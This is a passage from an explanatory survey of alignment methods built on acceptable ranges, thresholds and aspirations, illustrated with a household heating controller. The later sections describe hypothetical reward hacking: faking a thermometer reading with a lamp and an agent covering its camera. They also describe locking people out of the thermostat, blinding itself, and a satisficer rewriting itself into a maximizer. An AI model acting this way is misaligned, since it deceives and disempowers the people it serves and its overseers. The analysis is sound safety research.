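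Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already yes-or-no, and expect DPO to do better with consistent comparisons that contain few errors. One reason is that KTO largely ignores examples that fit the model's current behavior very badly, which protects the model from mislabeled data but can also stop it from learning difficult cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple classifier, KTO amounts to a variant of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to diffusion language models, and *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as matching or exceeding methods that need pairs.

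### Combining several kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, such as robot walking and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the tasks' true rewards. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind, then used each model to train agents.

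Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the two kinds that described groups of situations usually did best. When the researchers added errors, reward models trained on these two kinds also lost less accuracy than those trained on ratings or comparisons. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it would perform.

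Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind in one walking task, but no better than the average single kind in another. Metz and colleagues suspect that a well-chosen subset would work better than all six.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons rules out more possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, while a comparison can also rank courses of action with different starting points. But all three are relative judgments, so none of them sets a zero point.

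Neither study included acceptable ranges, and the first used simulated ratings, which had none of the anchoring or drift that affect real answers. Human labelers' answers in different formats can contradict each other, as Bansal and colleagues found with ratings and comparisons, so averaging them may blend two standards. Safe RLHF avoids this by using comparisons to set the order and labels to set the zero point. Zhao and colleagues similarly used a few ratings to fix the scale of their painting comparisons.

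### When people's ranges conflict

Suppose Chloe moves in with Anna and Ben. Anna accepts 16 to 23 °C, Ben accepts 20 to 22 °C and Chloe accepts 18 to 19 °C. No temperature suits all three, because Chloe's highest acceptable temperature is below Ben's lowest. If several ranges on one scale share no value, at least two of them don't overlap, so a controller can always identify two people whose answers conflict.

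| Rule for merging the ranges | Result | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: keep what everyone accepts | No temperature | – |
| Median endpoints: take the middle lower limit and the middle upper limit | 18 to 22 °C | Anna accepts all of it, Ben from 20 up, Chloe up to 19 |
| Counting: keep what the most people accept | 18 to 19 °C or 20 to 22 °C | Anna and Chloe, or Anna and Ben |

Using the intersection never overrides anyone, but it leaves the controller without a setting. Taking the median endpoints always produces a range, and one very strict or very tolerant person can't move it far. But the merged range isn't acceptable to the household, because it contains 19.5 °C, which only Anna accepts, even though two people accept 19 °C and two accept 20 °C. Counting acceptances shows the gap between Ben and Chloe, but it produces a tie that the controller has to break some other way.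 It could alternate between 19 and 20 °C, which would suit Anna every evening and each of the others half the time.

A developer who trains one model on everybody's answers also merges them, perhaps without noticing. If the controller learns a single temperature from all three ranges with the absolute projection loss, every setting from 19 to 20 °C has the same total loss, because 19 is one degree below Ben's range, 20 is one degree above Chloe's, and 19.5 is half a degree outside each. If the developer squares the distances, as is common, the total is 1 at 19 or 20 but only 0.5 at 19.5, so the model learns a setting that neither Ben nor Chloe accepts. Counting each missed range as 1 would avoid this, but that loss changes in sudden steps, so it doesn't suit the usual training methods. It is safer to learn each person's range separately and merge the ranges by an explicit rule.

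Models trained on labels or comparisons merge people's views as well. With its default weights, KTO favors the majority view when labels conflict, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this is unacceptable under many theories of fairness. Halpern and colleagues point out another problem with comparisons. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, and adding these to the candidates can change the other answers' scores, because an answer's score depends on which others it was compared with. Counting acceptances avoids this problem, since adding an option doesn't change how many people accept 19 °C.

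### When people gain by misreporting a range

People who know how the controller merges their answers may not answer honestly, because under intersection they can gain by claiming a narrower range than they would accept. Before Chloe moves in, the shared range is 20 to 22 °C, and a controller that picks the cheapest shared setting chooses 20. If Ben is happiest at 21, he can claim that 21 is his minimum, and the controller will choose 21 instead.

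Averaging the endpoints also rewards exaggeration. If Chloe answers honestly, the average range is 18 to 21.3 °C. If she claims to accept nothing above 18 °C, the average upper end falls to 21 °C, which is closer to her real limit.

*Aggregating Value Ranges* (Joseph Farfel and Vincent Conitzer, 2011) shows that using the median of each endpoint can remove this incentive. Its main example is a group of climate scientists who each give a range for future warming. Those ranges are closer to uncertainty intervals than to acceptable ranges, but the reasoning also applies to Anna, Ben and Chloe. Chloe's upper limit of 19 is below the median of 22. Lowering her limit would not change the median, and raising it above 22 would move the median away from her. The same reasoning applies to every person and both endpoints, so nobody can bring a median endpoint closer to their own by lying.

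That protection works if each person wants the ends of the merged range to be as close as possible to their own, but Chloe has to live with a single temperature. If the controller always chooses the midpoint of the merged range, honest answers give a range of 18 to 22 °C and a setting of 20 °C, which is too warm for her. If she overstates her tolerance for cold and claims to accept 16 to 19 °C, the median lower limit drops from 18 to 16 °C, the merged range becomes 16 to 22 °C, and the setting falls to 19 °C, which she accepts but Ben rejects.

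Counting has a different weakness, which is that people can benefit from reporting a narrower range than they would accept. Suppose the controller breaks ties by choosing the cheapest setting, and so picks 18 °C when everyone is honest. Anna accepts 18 but would rather have 20. If she claims to accept only 20 to 23 °C, then 18 has one supporter and 20 has two, so she gets the warmer room.

Anna gains by lying only because she prefers some acceptable temperatures to others. If people care only whether the setting is within their range, and the controller picks the temperature that the most people accept and breaks ties in a fixed order, nobody can gain by lying. Leaving out a temperature that Anna accepts can only make it less likely to win, and adding one that she rejects can only make that one more likely to win. People are therefore most likely to report their ranges honestly when they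 are equally satisfied with any value inside them.

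## Systems that aim to stay within a range

A heating controller can use Ben's limits in two ways. It can pursue one main objective within those limits, for example by spending as little as possible while keeping the room at 20 °C or more. Or it can count any setting within his limits as a success, without trying to maximize anything.

The first design keeps the room at exactly 20 °C every evening, because extra warmth costs money. If Ben's true minimum is 20.5 °C, the room is too cold every time. The second design treats 20 °C and 21 °C as equally good, so it can choose between them on other grounds, such as staying well away from both limits.

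### Maximizing one objective within limits

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the first design to language models. Its method, SITAlign, leaves the model's parameters alone and steers the model while it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In one of the paper's tests, the main objective is helpfulness and the limit concerns harmlessness. At each step, SITAlign looks for the next-token probabilities that maximize

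expected helpfulness − β × drift from the original probabilities

subject to

expected harmlessness ≥ threshold

"Expected" means averaged over the tokens the model might choose and the ways the answer might continue. The drift penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would write, and β sets its strength. The solution is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

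The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the weight on harmlessness. It is zero if the model would meet the threshold anyway and grows as the threshold becomes harder to meet.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and β is 1. The bold token leads to answers that score 2 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness. The cautious token leads to answers that score 0 and −8.

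| Harmlessness threshold | λ | Chance of the bold token | Expected harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0 | 88% | −15.05 |
| −12 | 0.25 | 50% | −12 |
| −10 | 0.39 | 25% | −10 |

A threshold of −16 has no effect, but a threshold of −12 binds, and λ rises until the two tokens are equally likely. The bold token still appears half the time, even though its score of −16 is below the threshold, because the limit applies only to the average score.

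Real answers involve many more tokens and no known scores, so SITAlign works by approximation:

1. It takes ten candidate tokens from the original model.
2. For each candidate, it generates ways of finishing the answer and scores them with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. It estimates λ with a formula, because an exact search at every token would take too long.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities and starts again.

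The paper proves bounds on how much these approximations can worsen a score that combines helpfulness with any shortfall in harmlessness, but these bounds don't limit the shortfall itself.

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the win-tie rate is the share it judged at least as good. The researchers chose thresholds that gave SITAlign a win-tie rate of 50% on the limited quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection of safety judgments that grew out of Safe RLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a rival method that maximizes a weighted sum of scores. In a second test, with a threshold on humor, the gain was about 10%.

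However, MOD's answers did better on harmlessness, so the two methods made different trade-offs. SITAlign's formula also contains a weighted sum for any fixed λ, and MOD might have closed the gap with a smaller weight on harmlessness. The result shows that a threshold can produce a useful trade-off without anyone choosing a weight by hand, but it is weaker evidence that thresholds beat weights in general.

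### Where the −12 came from

SITAlign's harmlessness threshold on PKU-SafeRLHF was −12, which the researchers derived from reward-model scores and GPT-4's judgments rather than by asking people for a number. They generated 20 answers to each test prompt with a small language model and scored them with a ready-made reward model. They sorted the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal bands and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless.

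Medical researchers estimate an acceptable level of symptoms in a similar way, by matching yes-or-no verdicts to a score. In those studies, patients judged their own condition, whereas here one model judged the answers and another supplied the scale. The paper suggests that human feedback could refine the threshold.

Even if GPT-4's verdicts matched people's, −12 would not cleanly separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, since up to a tenth of the answers above it were harmful by the same verdicts. The 50% win-tie rate doesn't separate them either, because it compares the answers with a baseline model's, and both sets could be unacceptable.

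When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then leveled off, while helpfulness fell. They concluded that harmlessness only needs to meet a threshold, not be maximized. GPT-4 supplied both the judgments used to set the threshold and the scores in this test, so people with stricter standards might have found that harmlessness kept improving after GPT-4's scores leveled off.

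### Finding the multiplier

SITAlign estimates a new λ for every token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead find a single λ in advance. Their method, LARA, scores each answer by

reward − λ × cost

where a higher cost means a more harmful answer, as in Safe RLHF. Raising λ can never raise the average cost, so a simple search finds the right value. With the two tokens above and a threshold of −12, a search between 0 and 1 would first try 0.5. That gives an expected harmlessness of −8.95, which is stricter than necessary. The search would then try 0.25, which gives exactly −12.

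LARA runs this search on a small set of calibration prompts. The result is what economists call a shadow price, the rate at which the main objective falls as the limit becomes stricter. In the token example, λ = 0.25 means that raising the threshold slightly lowers helpfulness by about a quarter of the increase, after allowing for the drift penalty.

Because LARA's limit applies to the average over all prompts, very harmless answers about cooking can offset harmful answers about weapons. SITAlign's limit applies separately to each choice of token, so it allows less of this offsetting. LARA's λ can also be wrong if users ask different questions from those in the calibration set. The link between λ and the limit is exact only for methods that sample or rank complete answers. When a system applies the same score token by token, λ is a reasonable guess.

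Training methods face a harder problem, because the model changes while λ is adjusting to it. A typical rule raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The model may respond too late, in which case it and λ both overshoot and swing back. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to damp these oscillations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit.

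*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an adjustable λ but gives it a maximum. If the maximum is too low, the model could gain more reward by exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty.

Most of these methods calculate the weight on the limit, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* requires the developer to choose the size of the fixed penalty. In every case, the system still maximizes a score. Once Ben's controller meets his temperature limit, it tries to lower bills as aggressively as it would without the limit.

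### Aiming only for the acceptable set

The second design comes mainly from the SatisfIA project, a research team led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project expresses goals as ranges for measurable quantities, which it calls aspirations. In its example, a powerful system that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

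The project distinguishes aspiration-based systems from satisficing systems, which have a score for which more is better and stop once it is high enough. An aspiration-based system has no such score, and a value above the range is as much a failure as one below it.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) works out how such a system can plan. The system keeps a running total of each relevant quantity, such as money spent or fruit bought. Its goal, called an aspiration, is a convex set of acceptable expected totals, meaning totals averaged over everything that might happen. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for no more than €1 each. Ten apples for €8 would be acceptable, as would six apples and four oranges for €10.

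The set of acceptable totals has to be convex because the system sometimes chooses between actions at random. The expected total then lies between those of the separate actions, and convexity ensures that it is acceptable if theirs are.

To plan, the system must calculate which expected totals it can still achieve from each situation. These totals make up the situation's feasibility set. The system calculates these sets backward from the end of the task, when nothing remains to be added to the total. An action's feasibility set combines the action's immediate change to the total with the feasibility sets of the situations that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. A situation's feasibility set then contains every expected total the system can achieve by choosing or mixing the actions available there.

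With several quantities, the exact sets can have complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues replace each one with a simpler shape inside it. The simpler shape is an interval for one quantity, a triangle for two, and a pyramid with four corners for three. Each corner is the expected result of following one fixed plan. With a single quantity, one plan makes the total as low as possible and the other makes it as high as possible.

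The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, along with others that can counterbalance it.
2. For each candidate, it shifts the current aspiration into the range that the action can achieve, and shrinks it if necessary.
3. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that their aspirations, averaged together, fall within the current one. It gives the freely chosen action as much probability as this allows.
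4. It acts, sees what happens, and passes on an aspiration for the rest of the task.

### Two evenings of heating

Suppose Ben wants the heating to use 9 to 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over two evenings. Less would leave the house damp, and more would cost too much. The controller has three settings each evening. Low always uses 2 kWh and high always uses 8. Automatic uses 4 kWh on a mild evening and 6 on a cold one, and mild and cold evenings are equally likely.

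On the second evening, the controller can achieve any expected use from 2 to 8 kWh. Adding this to the first evening's use gives the feasible totals in the table. The last two columns show how the method moves the aspiration of 9 to 11 kWh to fit each setting.

| First evening | Feasible expected total | Aspiration for both evenings | Aspiration for the second evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2 kWh | 4 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |
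| Automatic, 5 kWh on average | 7 to 13 | 9 to 11 | 4 to 6 |
| High, 8 kWh | 10 to 16 | 10 to 12 | 2 to 4 |

Ben asked for 9 to 11, which already lies within automatic's feasible range, so automatic needs no adjustment and the controller can choose it with certainty. The controller could also toss a coin between low and high, because the average of 8 to 10 and 10 to 12 is 9 to 11.

Suppose it chooses automatic. On the second evening it has to use 4 to 6 kWh on average, and choosing automatic again gives an average of 5. If it starts from the high setting instead, it has to balance it with low. It can then choose high at most two-thirds of the time, for an average of

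2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 2 = 6 kWh

Either choice keeps the expected total for both evenings between 9 and 11 kWh.

The weather on the first evening doesn't change the second evening's aspiration. After a mild evening, which used 4 kWh, the controller still aims for 4 to 6, so the expected total is 8 to 10. After a cold evening, which used 6 kWh, the expected total is 10 to 12. The two cases average 9 to 11, but two mild evenings on automatic use only 8 kWh, which leaves Ben's house damp.

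The controller could have made up for the weather by aiming for 5 to 7 kWh after a mild evening and 3 to 5 after a cold one. The general scheme allows this, but the paper's main rule instead keeps the middle of the aspiration at the same relative position within whatever is still feasible, which simplifies the calculation.

The example also shows why the upper limit matters. If Ben had asked only for at least 9 kWh, the controller could have run the heating on high both evenings, used 16 kWh and met the request.

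### What the guarantee requires

Dima and colleagues prove that their method fulfills any aspiration that overlaps with what is feasible at the start. At every step, the system sets an aspiration for each possible next situation that it can meet from there, and the average of these aspirations lies within the current one.

The proof assumes a finite environment in which no situation can occur twice. Adding a clock satisfies the second condition, because Monday evening and Tuesday evening are then different situations. The system must also know the probability of every consequence of every action. If 80% of evenings are cold but the controller believes only half are, automatic uses 5.6 kWh on average. Two evenings then use an average of 11.2 kWh, which is outside Ben's range even though the controller has followed the method correctly.

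These conditions suit a household appliance better than a general-purpose assistant. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, and nobody can list these for a system that talks to people or browses the web. A learning algorithm could estimate the corner plans instead, and the paper reports encouraging early experiments with a single quantity. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimates are.

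A system can usually meet an aspiration in many ways, so it can use other criteria to choose among them. For example, it might prefer actions that keep the total predictable or that resemble what people normally do. The paper advises against optimizing these criteria strictly and suggests making better-scoring actions more likely but not certain.

### Acceptable on average

Suppose a controller heats the room to 10 °C on half of all evenings and to 32 °C on the other half. The average is

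(10 + 32) / 2 = 21 °C

which is in the middle of Ben's range. This plan fulfills an aspiration for an average temperature of 20 to 22 °C, and Ben rejects the result every evening.

For some quantities, the average is what matters. If Ben has a monthly heating budget, cheap evenings make up for expensive ones. Temperature is different, because a hot Tuesday evening doesn't make up for a freezing Monday evening. A person who states a limit should therefore also say whether it applies to each case or to a total.

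A preference for predictable totals would count against the plan that alternates between 10 and 32 °C, since its temperatures have a standard deviation of 11 degrees. Dima and colleagues also describe aspirations for the probabilities of events, which address the problem more directly. The controller could record a 1 if the temperature stayed between 20 and 22 °C all evening and a 0 if it didn't. The average of this record is the probability of an acceptable evening, and Ben could ask for at least 0.95. The alternating plan scores 0.

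He would still need a second limit for the other 5% of evenings, because an evening at 19 °C and one with frozen pipes both count as 0. He could also require the chance of falling below 10 °C to be at most 0.001.

Language models have the same problem with averages. Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers, but *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that this guarantees nothing about the worst ones. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −1, which is safe, and the other five have a cost of 10. The table shows the results of applying different rules to these answers.

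| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost is at most 0 | −0.45 | Pass |
| At most 1% of answers cost more than 0 | 5% | Fail |
| The worst 5% of answers have an average cost of at most 0 | 10 | Fail |
| Every answer costs at most 0 | Five cost more | Fail |

The second rule is a chance constraint, an idea that Charnes and Cooper, the founders of goal programming, published in 1959. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language models. The third rule uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst share of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that can follow different versions of this measure, so a user or designer can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

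*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. At every cost level, the new model must give no more answers above that level than the reference model does. If six of the reference model's 100 answers have a cost of 12 and the rest have a cost of −1, the answers in the table pass this test. They improve on the reference model's answers, but five of them are still harmful.

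Requiring every answer to stay within the range is the strictest rule and the hardest to train for. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* enforces its limit only on average, on the grounds that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, since training would then depend on the single worst violation.

A system can instead check each option when it has to choose. The model described by Hegelich and colleagues predicts how well each proposed action serves each goal and compares the predictions with its floors. In 80 test cases where every proposed action was unacceptable, it refused them all. In another set of cases, where a safe action was available, it chose that action 71% of the time, refused everything the other 29%, and never approved an unsafe action. However, an unsafe action will pass if the model wrongly scores it as safe.

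### From aspirations to human power

Heitzig's more recent work has moved away from aspiration sets. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. They measure a person's power roughly as

power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of (chance of reaching the goal)²)

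A thermostat that reliably reaches either of two temperatures gives Ben log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. One that offers four temperatures but reaches the chosen one only half the time gives him log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because the formula squares each probability, which gives less weight to unreliable options.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from a list of desirable properties and combine it across people in a way that favors equality. With one choice of parameters, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while one person with 3 bits and another with 1 bit have a combined score of 0.68.

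A higher value of this score is always better, so the design no longer aims for a range. The system maximizes the score "softly", so it is more likely to choose better actions but never certain to. According to the 2025 paper, the purpose is to avoid the risks of overoptimization.

The system has no information about what people want and doesn't estimate it, so it doesn't need Ben's acceptable range. His range of 20 to 22 °C is one of many goals he might have. The designers' choices therefore matter more, because the designers decide which possible goals count, how strongly to favor equality and how softly to maximize.

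### Who sets the threshold

Most of these methods take the limit as given and explain how to enforce it. The table shows where each limit comes from.

| Method | What it limits | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SITAlign | Expected harmlessness | Researchers, using a reward model's scores and GPT-4's verdicts |
| LARA | Average cost | An input that the method calls a safety budget |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Average cost | A predefined number |
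| *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* | Average cost | A "user-specified" number |
| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | The distribution of costs | The behavior of a reference model |
| *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* | How much weight the worst answers get | A setting that users or designers choose |
| Hegelich and colleagues' model | Each action's score on each goal | A table written by the system's operator |
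| Aspiration-based agents | Expected totals | Whoever gives the system its task |

A "user" in this literature may be a company that deploys a model rather than a person who talks to it. Even a willing person would struggle to supply some of these numbers. Ben can say that he wants at least 20 °C because he knows what a degree feels like, but he has no such experience with a cost of −0.5 or a harmlessness score of −12. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* acknowledges that it doesn't fully settle how users or designers should choose the level of risk, and suggests that future work could calibrate that level with data on people's behavior or preferences.

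Safe RLHF partly addresses this problem, because its crowdworkers' safety labels give meaning to a cost limit of zero on a single answer. Later processing can remove that meaning. *MultiRisk* (2025), which enforces several risk budgets at once, shifts each cost in its language model test so that the lowest possible value is zero. A budget on that scale measures distance from the best possible answer, so someone has to convert it to find people's limit.

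Leaving the limit out for the system to learn from past decisions doesn't work well either. Hegelich and colleagues show why with a system that learns from decisions made under two priorities, such as keeping a service running and containing a security breach. If each priority applied half the time and nothing in the data shows which, the best prediction is a 50% chance of each action. If one priority applied 70% of the time, a system that picks the most likely action will always follow that priority. Its operator can't change this without an input that specifies the current priority.

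SITAlign could find its threshold using people's verdicts instead of GPT-4's. Suppose Anna and Ben both want at least 90% of answers to be acceptable. If Anna accepts 90% of the answers that score −12 or more and Ben accepts only 75% of the same answers, Ben needs a higher threshold. SITAlign could give each of them their own threshold without retraining the model. Anna and Ben would only have to judge answers, which is easier than naming a score, but they or the developer would still have to decide that one unacceptable answer in ten is tolerable.

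## The argument that acceptable ranges are harder to exploit

Suppose a controller gives each temperature a comfort score for Ben. The score is accurate up to 24 °C, but above that it keeps rising because of an error. A controller that maximizes the score will make the room as hot as it can, while one that aims for 20 to 22 °C doesn't need to go near the temperatures where the score is wrong.

The claim that acceptable ranges are harder to exploit generalizes from cases like this. It needs four premises:

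1. People can report a set of outcomes whose members they would accept.
2. The system can tell whether an outcome is in that set.
3. Once the outcome is in the set, the system stops pushing.
4. The system uses its remaining freedom harmlessly.

If the first two premises held perfectly, the other two would be unnecessary, because any outcome in the set would be fine however the system reached it. But people forget things and sensors fail, so some outcomes that pass the test are bad. A maximizer is likely to find them, because the options with the highest scores are often unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this problem for systems that pick the highest-scoring of many answers using a reward model that is accurate only on typical ones. The last two premises give a reason to expect a system aiming for a range to find bad outcomes less often.

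### Rough answers and forgotten quantities

Anchors and wording can move Ben's stated minimum by a degree or more, so the set he reports won't be exact. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that rough answers can be enough. He imagines a system that maximizes a mixture of two things people care about:

U = q × (satisfaction of preferences) + (1 − q) × (happiness)

The result depends heavily on the weight q. At 5%, people are generally happy, and they get what they want as long as it doesn't make them unhappy. At 95%, they get what they want unless it would make them very miserable. Armstrong considers both outcomes adequate and thinks few people would risk the survival of the universe to get one rather than the other. The disastrous outcomes occur toward the ends of the scale. At 0%, people are happy but their wishes count for nothing, and at 100%, they might get everything they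 choose and be miserable.

A critic asked why 5% isn't already too close to 0. The critic reasoned that if preferences were all that mattered, and the lower weight halved how well the system satisfied them, the loss would be as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Armstrong replied that human values are too loosely defined for any single weight to be the true one, but conceded that he couldn't say precisely where the safe region ends.

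By this reasoning, recording Ben's minimum as 19.5 °C instead of 20 °C does little harm. Forgetting to ask about a quantity is more serious, because the controller then gives that quantity no weight, which is one of Armstrong's extremes.

*New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that trades on the stock market to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Asking for a profit of $9,000 to $11,000 instead of the largest possible profit would probably make a crash less likely, though it wouldn't rule one out. There are many ways to earn $10,000 without disturbing the market, while the largest profits might require moving prices a long way.

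Naming more limits also helps. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that the more quantities a system has to keep within limits, the more likely a forgotten quantity is to depend on one already listed. A limit on humidity, for example, would give Ben some protection from mold, but none from harms unconnected to anything on his list.

Language models may be able to supply some of the limits that people leave unstated. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, and it refused on the grounds that its goal was to save lives and reduce suffering. The model applied a limit that nobody had stated, but only after Thorstad described the harmful plan.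 A system that searches for plans by itself would have to notice such problems unprompted.

### Faking an acceptable reading

Even a complete list of limits applies only to what the system can measure. Thorstad describes an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A threshold, such as at most two dry tomatoes in view, wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent sees none with the bucket on.

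Ben's controller could do something similar by switching on a lamp next to the thermometer. Suppose heating the living room to 21 °C costs €4 and heating only the thermometer costs 10 cents. Both produce a reading of 21 °C and stay within his budget. His upper limit would rule out a faked reading of 35 °C, but not one that the controller had adjusted to 21 °C.

A threshold can still reduce the incentive to cheat. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Suppose a good teacher's students average 80 points, a weak teacher's average 60, and drilling for the test adds 15 points but leaves students knowing less. If pay rises with every point, both teachers gain by drilling. If every teacher whose students average at least 70 gets the same bonus, the good teacher can earn it without drilling, but the weak teacher can't.

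The good teacher also has to care somewhat about real learning, since otherwise the teacher has no reason to avoid drilling. Similarly, Ben's range removes the need for the lamp only if the controller can meet his limits honestly, and even then something must favor the honest method. When it is 0 °C outside, no honest setting meets both his temperature and cost limits. The lamp is then the only way to pass, so a range that is impossible to meet honestly can encourage cheating.

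One remedy is to distrust unfamiliar cases. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Similarly, a controller could count a warm thermometer reading as outside the range if the boiler is off. This works only when the faked result looks unusual.

### Never certain enough

Even if the thermometer is accurate and the room is at 21 °C, the controller may have a reason to keep acting, because the room could leave the range later. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that a threshold goal is equivalent to a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A system that maximizes the average of this score will try to make success as likely as possible.

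Suppose the room stays in Ben's range on 99% of evenings. On 0.9% of evenings somebody turns the dial too far, and on 0.1% the boiler breaks down. Locking the occupants out of the thermostat would prevent the first problem and raise the success rate to 99.9%.

| Plan | Chance of staying in range | Controller that maximizes this chance | Controller that needs at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the thermostat unlocked | 99% | Rejects it | Can choose it |
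| Lock the occupants out | 99.9% | Chooses it | Can choose it |

Failures would fall from about four evenings a year to about one every three years. The average score would rise by only 0.009, but nothing in the controller's goal counts against the lock. The controller would then have a reason to install a second boiler, and after that to guard against even rarer failures. The range doesn't limit how much effort the controller puts into keeping the temperature within it.

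Requiring a success rate of at least 95% removes the pressure to lock the thermostat but still allows it, because 99.9% also meets the requirement. Ben could add an upper limit and accept only success rates from 95% to 99.5%. That would rule out the lock, but a controller that exceeded 99.5% without the lock would then have to fail on some evenings on purpose.

Telling the system never to let its expected success fall below the required level creates a different problem. According to another comment on Armstrong's post, such a system could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached that level, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information. For example, Ben's controller could stop reading the thermometer.

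### Turning into a maximizer

The satisficer in Armstrong's post stops at a required level of expected utility. If its target is nine paperclips, being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. It doesn't make more or keep counting the ones it has.

Armstrong worries that a satisficer that can edit its own program may turn itself into a maximizer, because that may be the easiest way to reach its target. A system that maximizes expected paperclips will, on average, produce at least as many as one that doesn't.

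A commenter gives an example in which it has to. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and could expect

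½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second plan reaches her target, so she rewrites herself.

Sally needs to change her program only because she decides one step at a time. If she could commit in advance to refusing the nine, she would reach her target without the change, although she would behave exactly like a maximizer in this game. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target doesn't need to become a maximizer. But doing so would usually meet the target too, and Armstrong's definition doesn't specify how a satisficer chooses between acceptable actions, so it might change anyway. It might also build a separate maximizer, which could keep running after the satisficer's target was met.

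Another commenter proposes a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot this range, so the system has a reason not to become or build one. This is an advantage over a threshold, which has no upper limit. But a range doesn't rule out every kind of maximizer. A system that maximizes the chance of staying within the range wouldn't overshoot it, and would lock the thermostat.

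In the planning method described by Dima and colleagues, a goal that starts with only a minimum can gain an upper limit at later steps. At first, the system accepts any total from that minimum up to the highest it could achieve. But the method shifts and shrinks this target range to fit each action, so the range for a later step can end below the highest total still possible. The system then avoids maximizing in some situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximize.

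### Random choice and safety criteria

A controller that needs only a 95% success rate can meet that target whether or not it locks the thermostat, so it needs some other way to choose. Dima and colleagues regard choosing at random among adequate actions as a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

How much protection this gives depends on how rare harmful actions are and how often the system chooses. If 1 in 100 acceptable plans is harmful and the controller draws a new plan every evening, the chance of at least one harmful plan in a year is

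1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ = 97%

If only one plan in a million is harmful, the chance is about 0.04%. Nobody knows the proportion for a general-purpose system, and it depends on how the designers divide possible behavior into plans.

In the paper's proposal, besides choosing at random, the system can prefer predictable totals, normal human behavior, and actions with low disordering potential. Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the future could become if the system failed internally or tried to cause disorder. If the system can choose among N futures and each choice has a guaranteed result, its disordering potential is log₂ N bits. A controller with two settings has 1 bit, and one that also operates doors and windows, with 16 combinations in all, has 4 bits.

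The system combines these criteria into a penalty, which determines how likely each action is:

probability of an action ∝ e^(−β × penalty)

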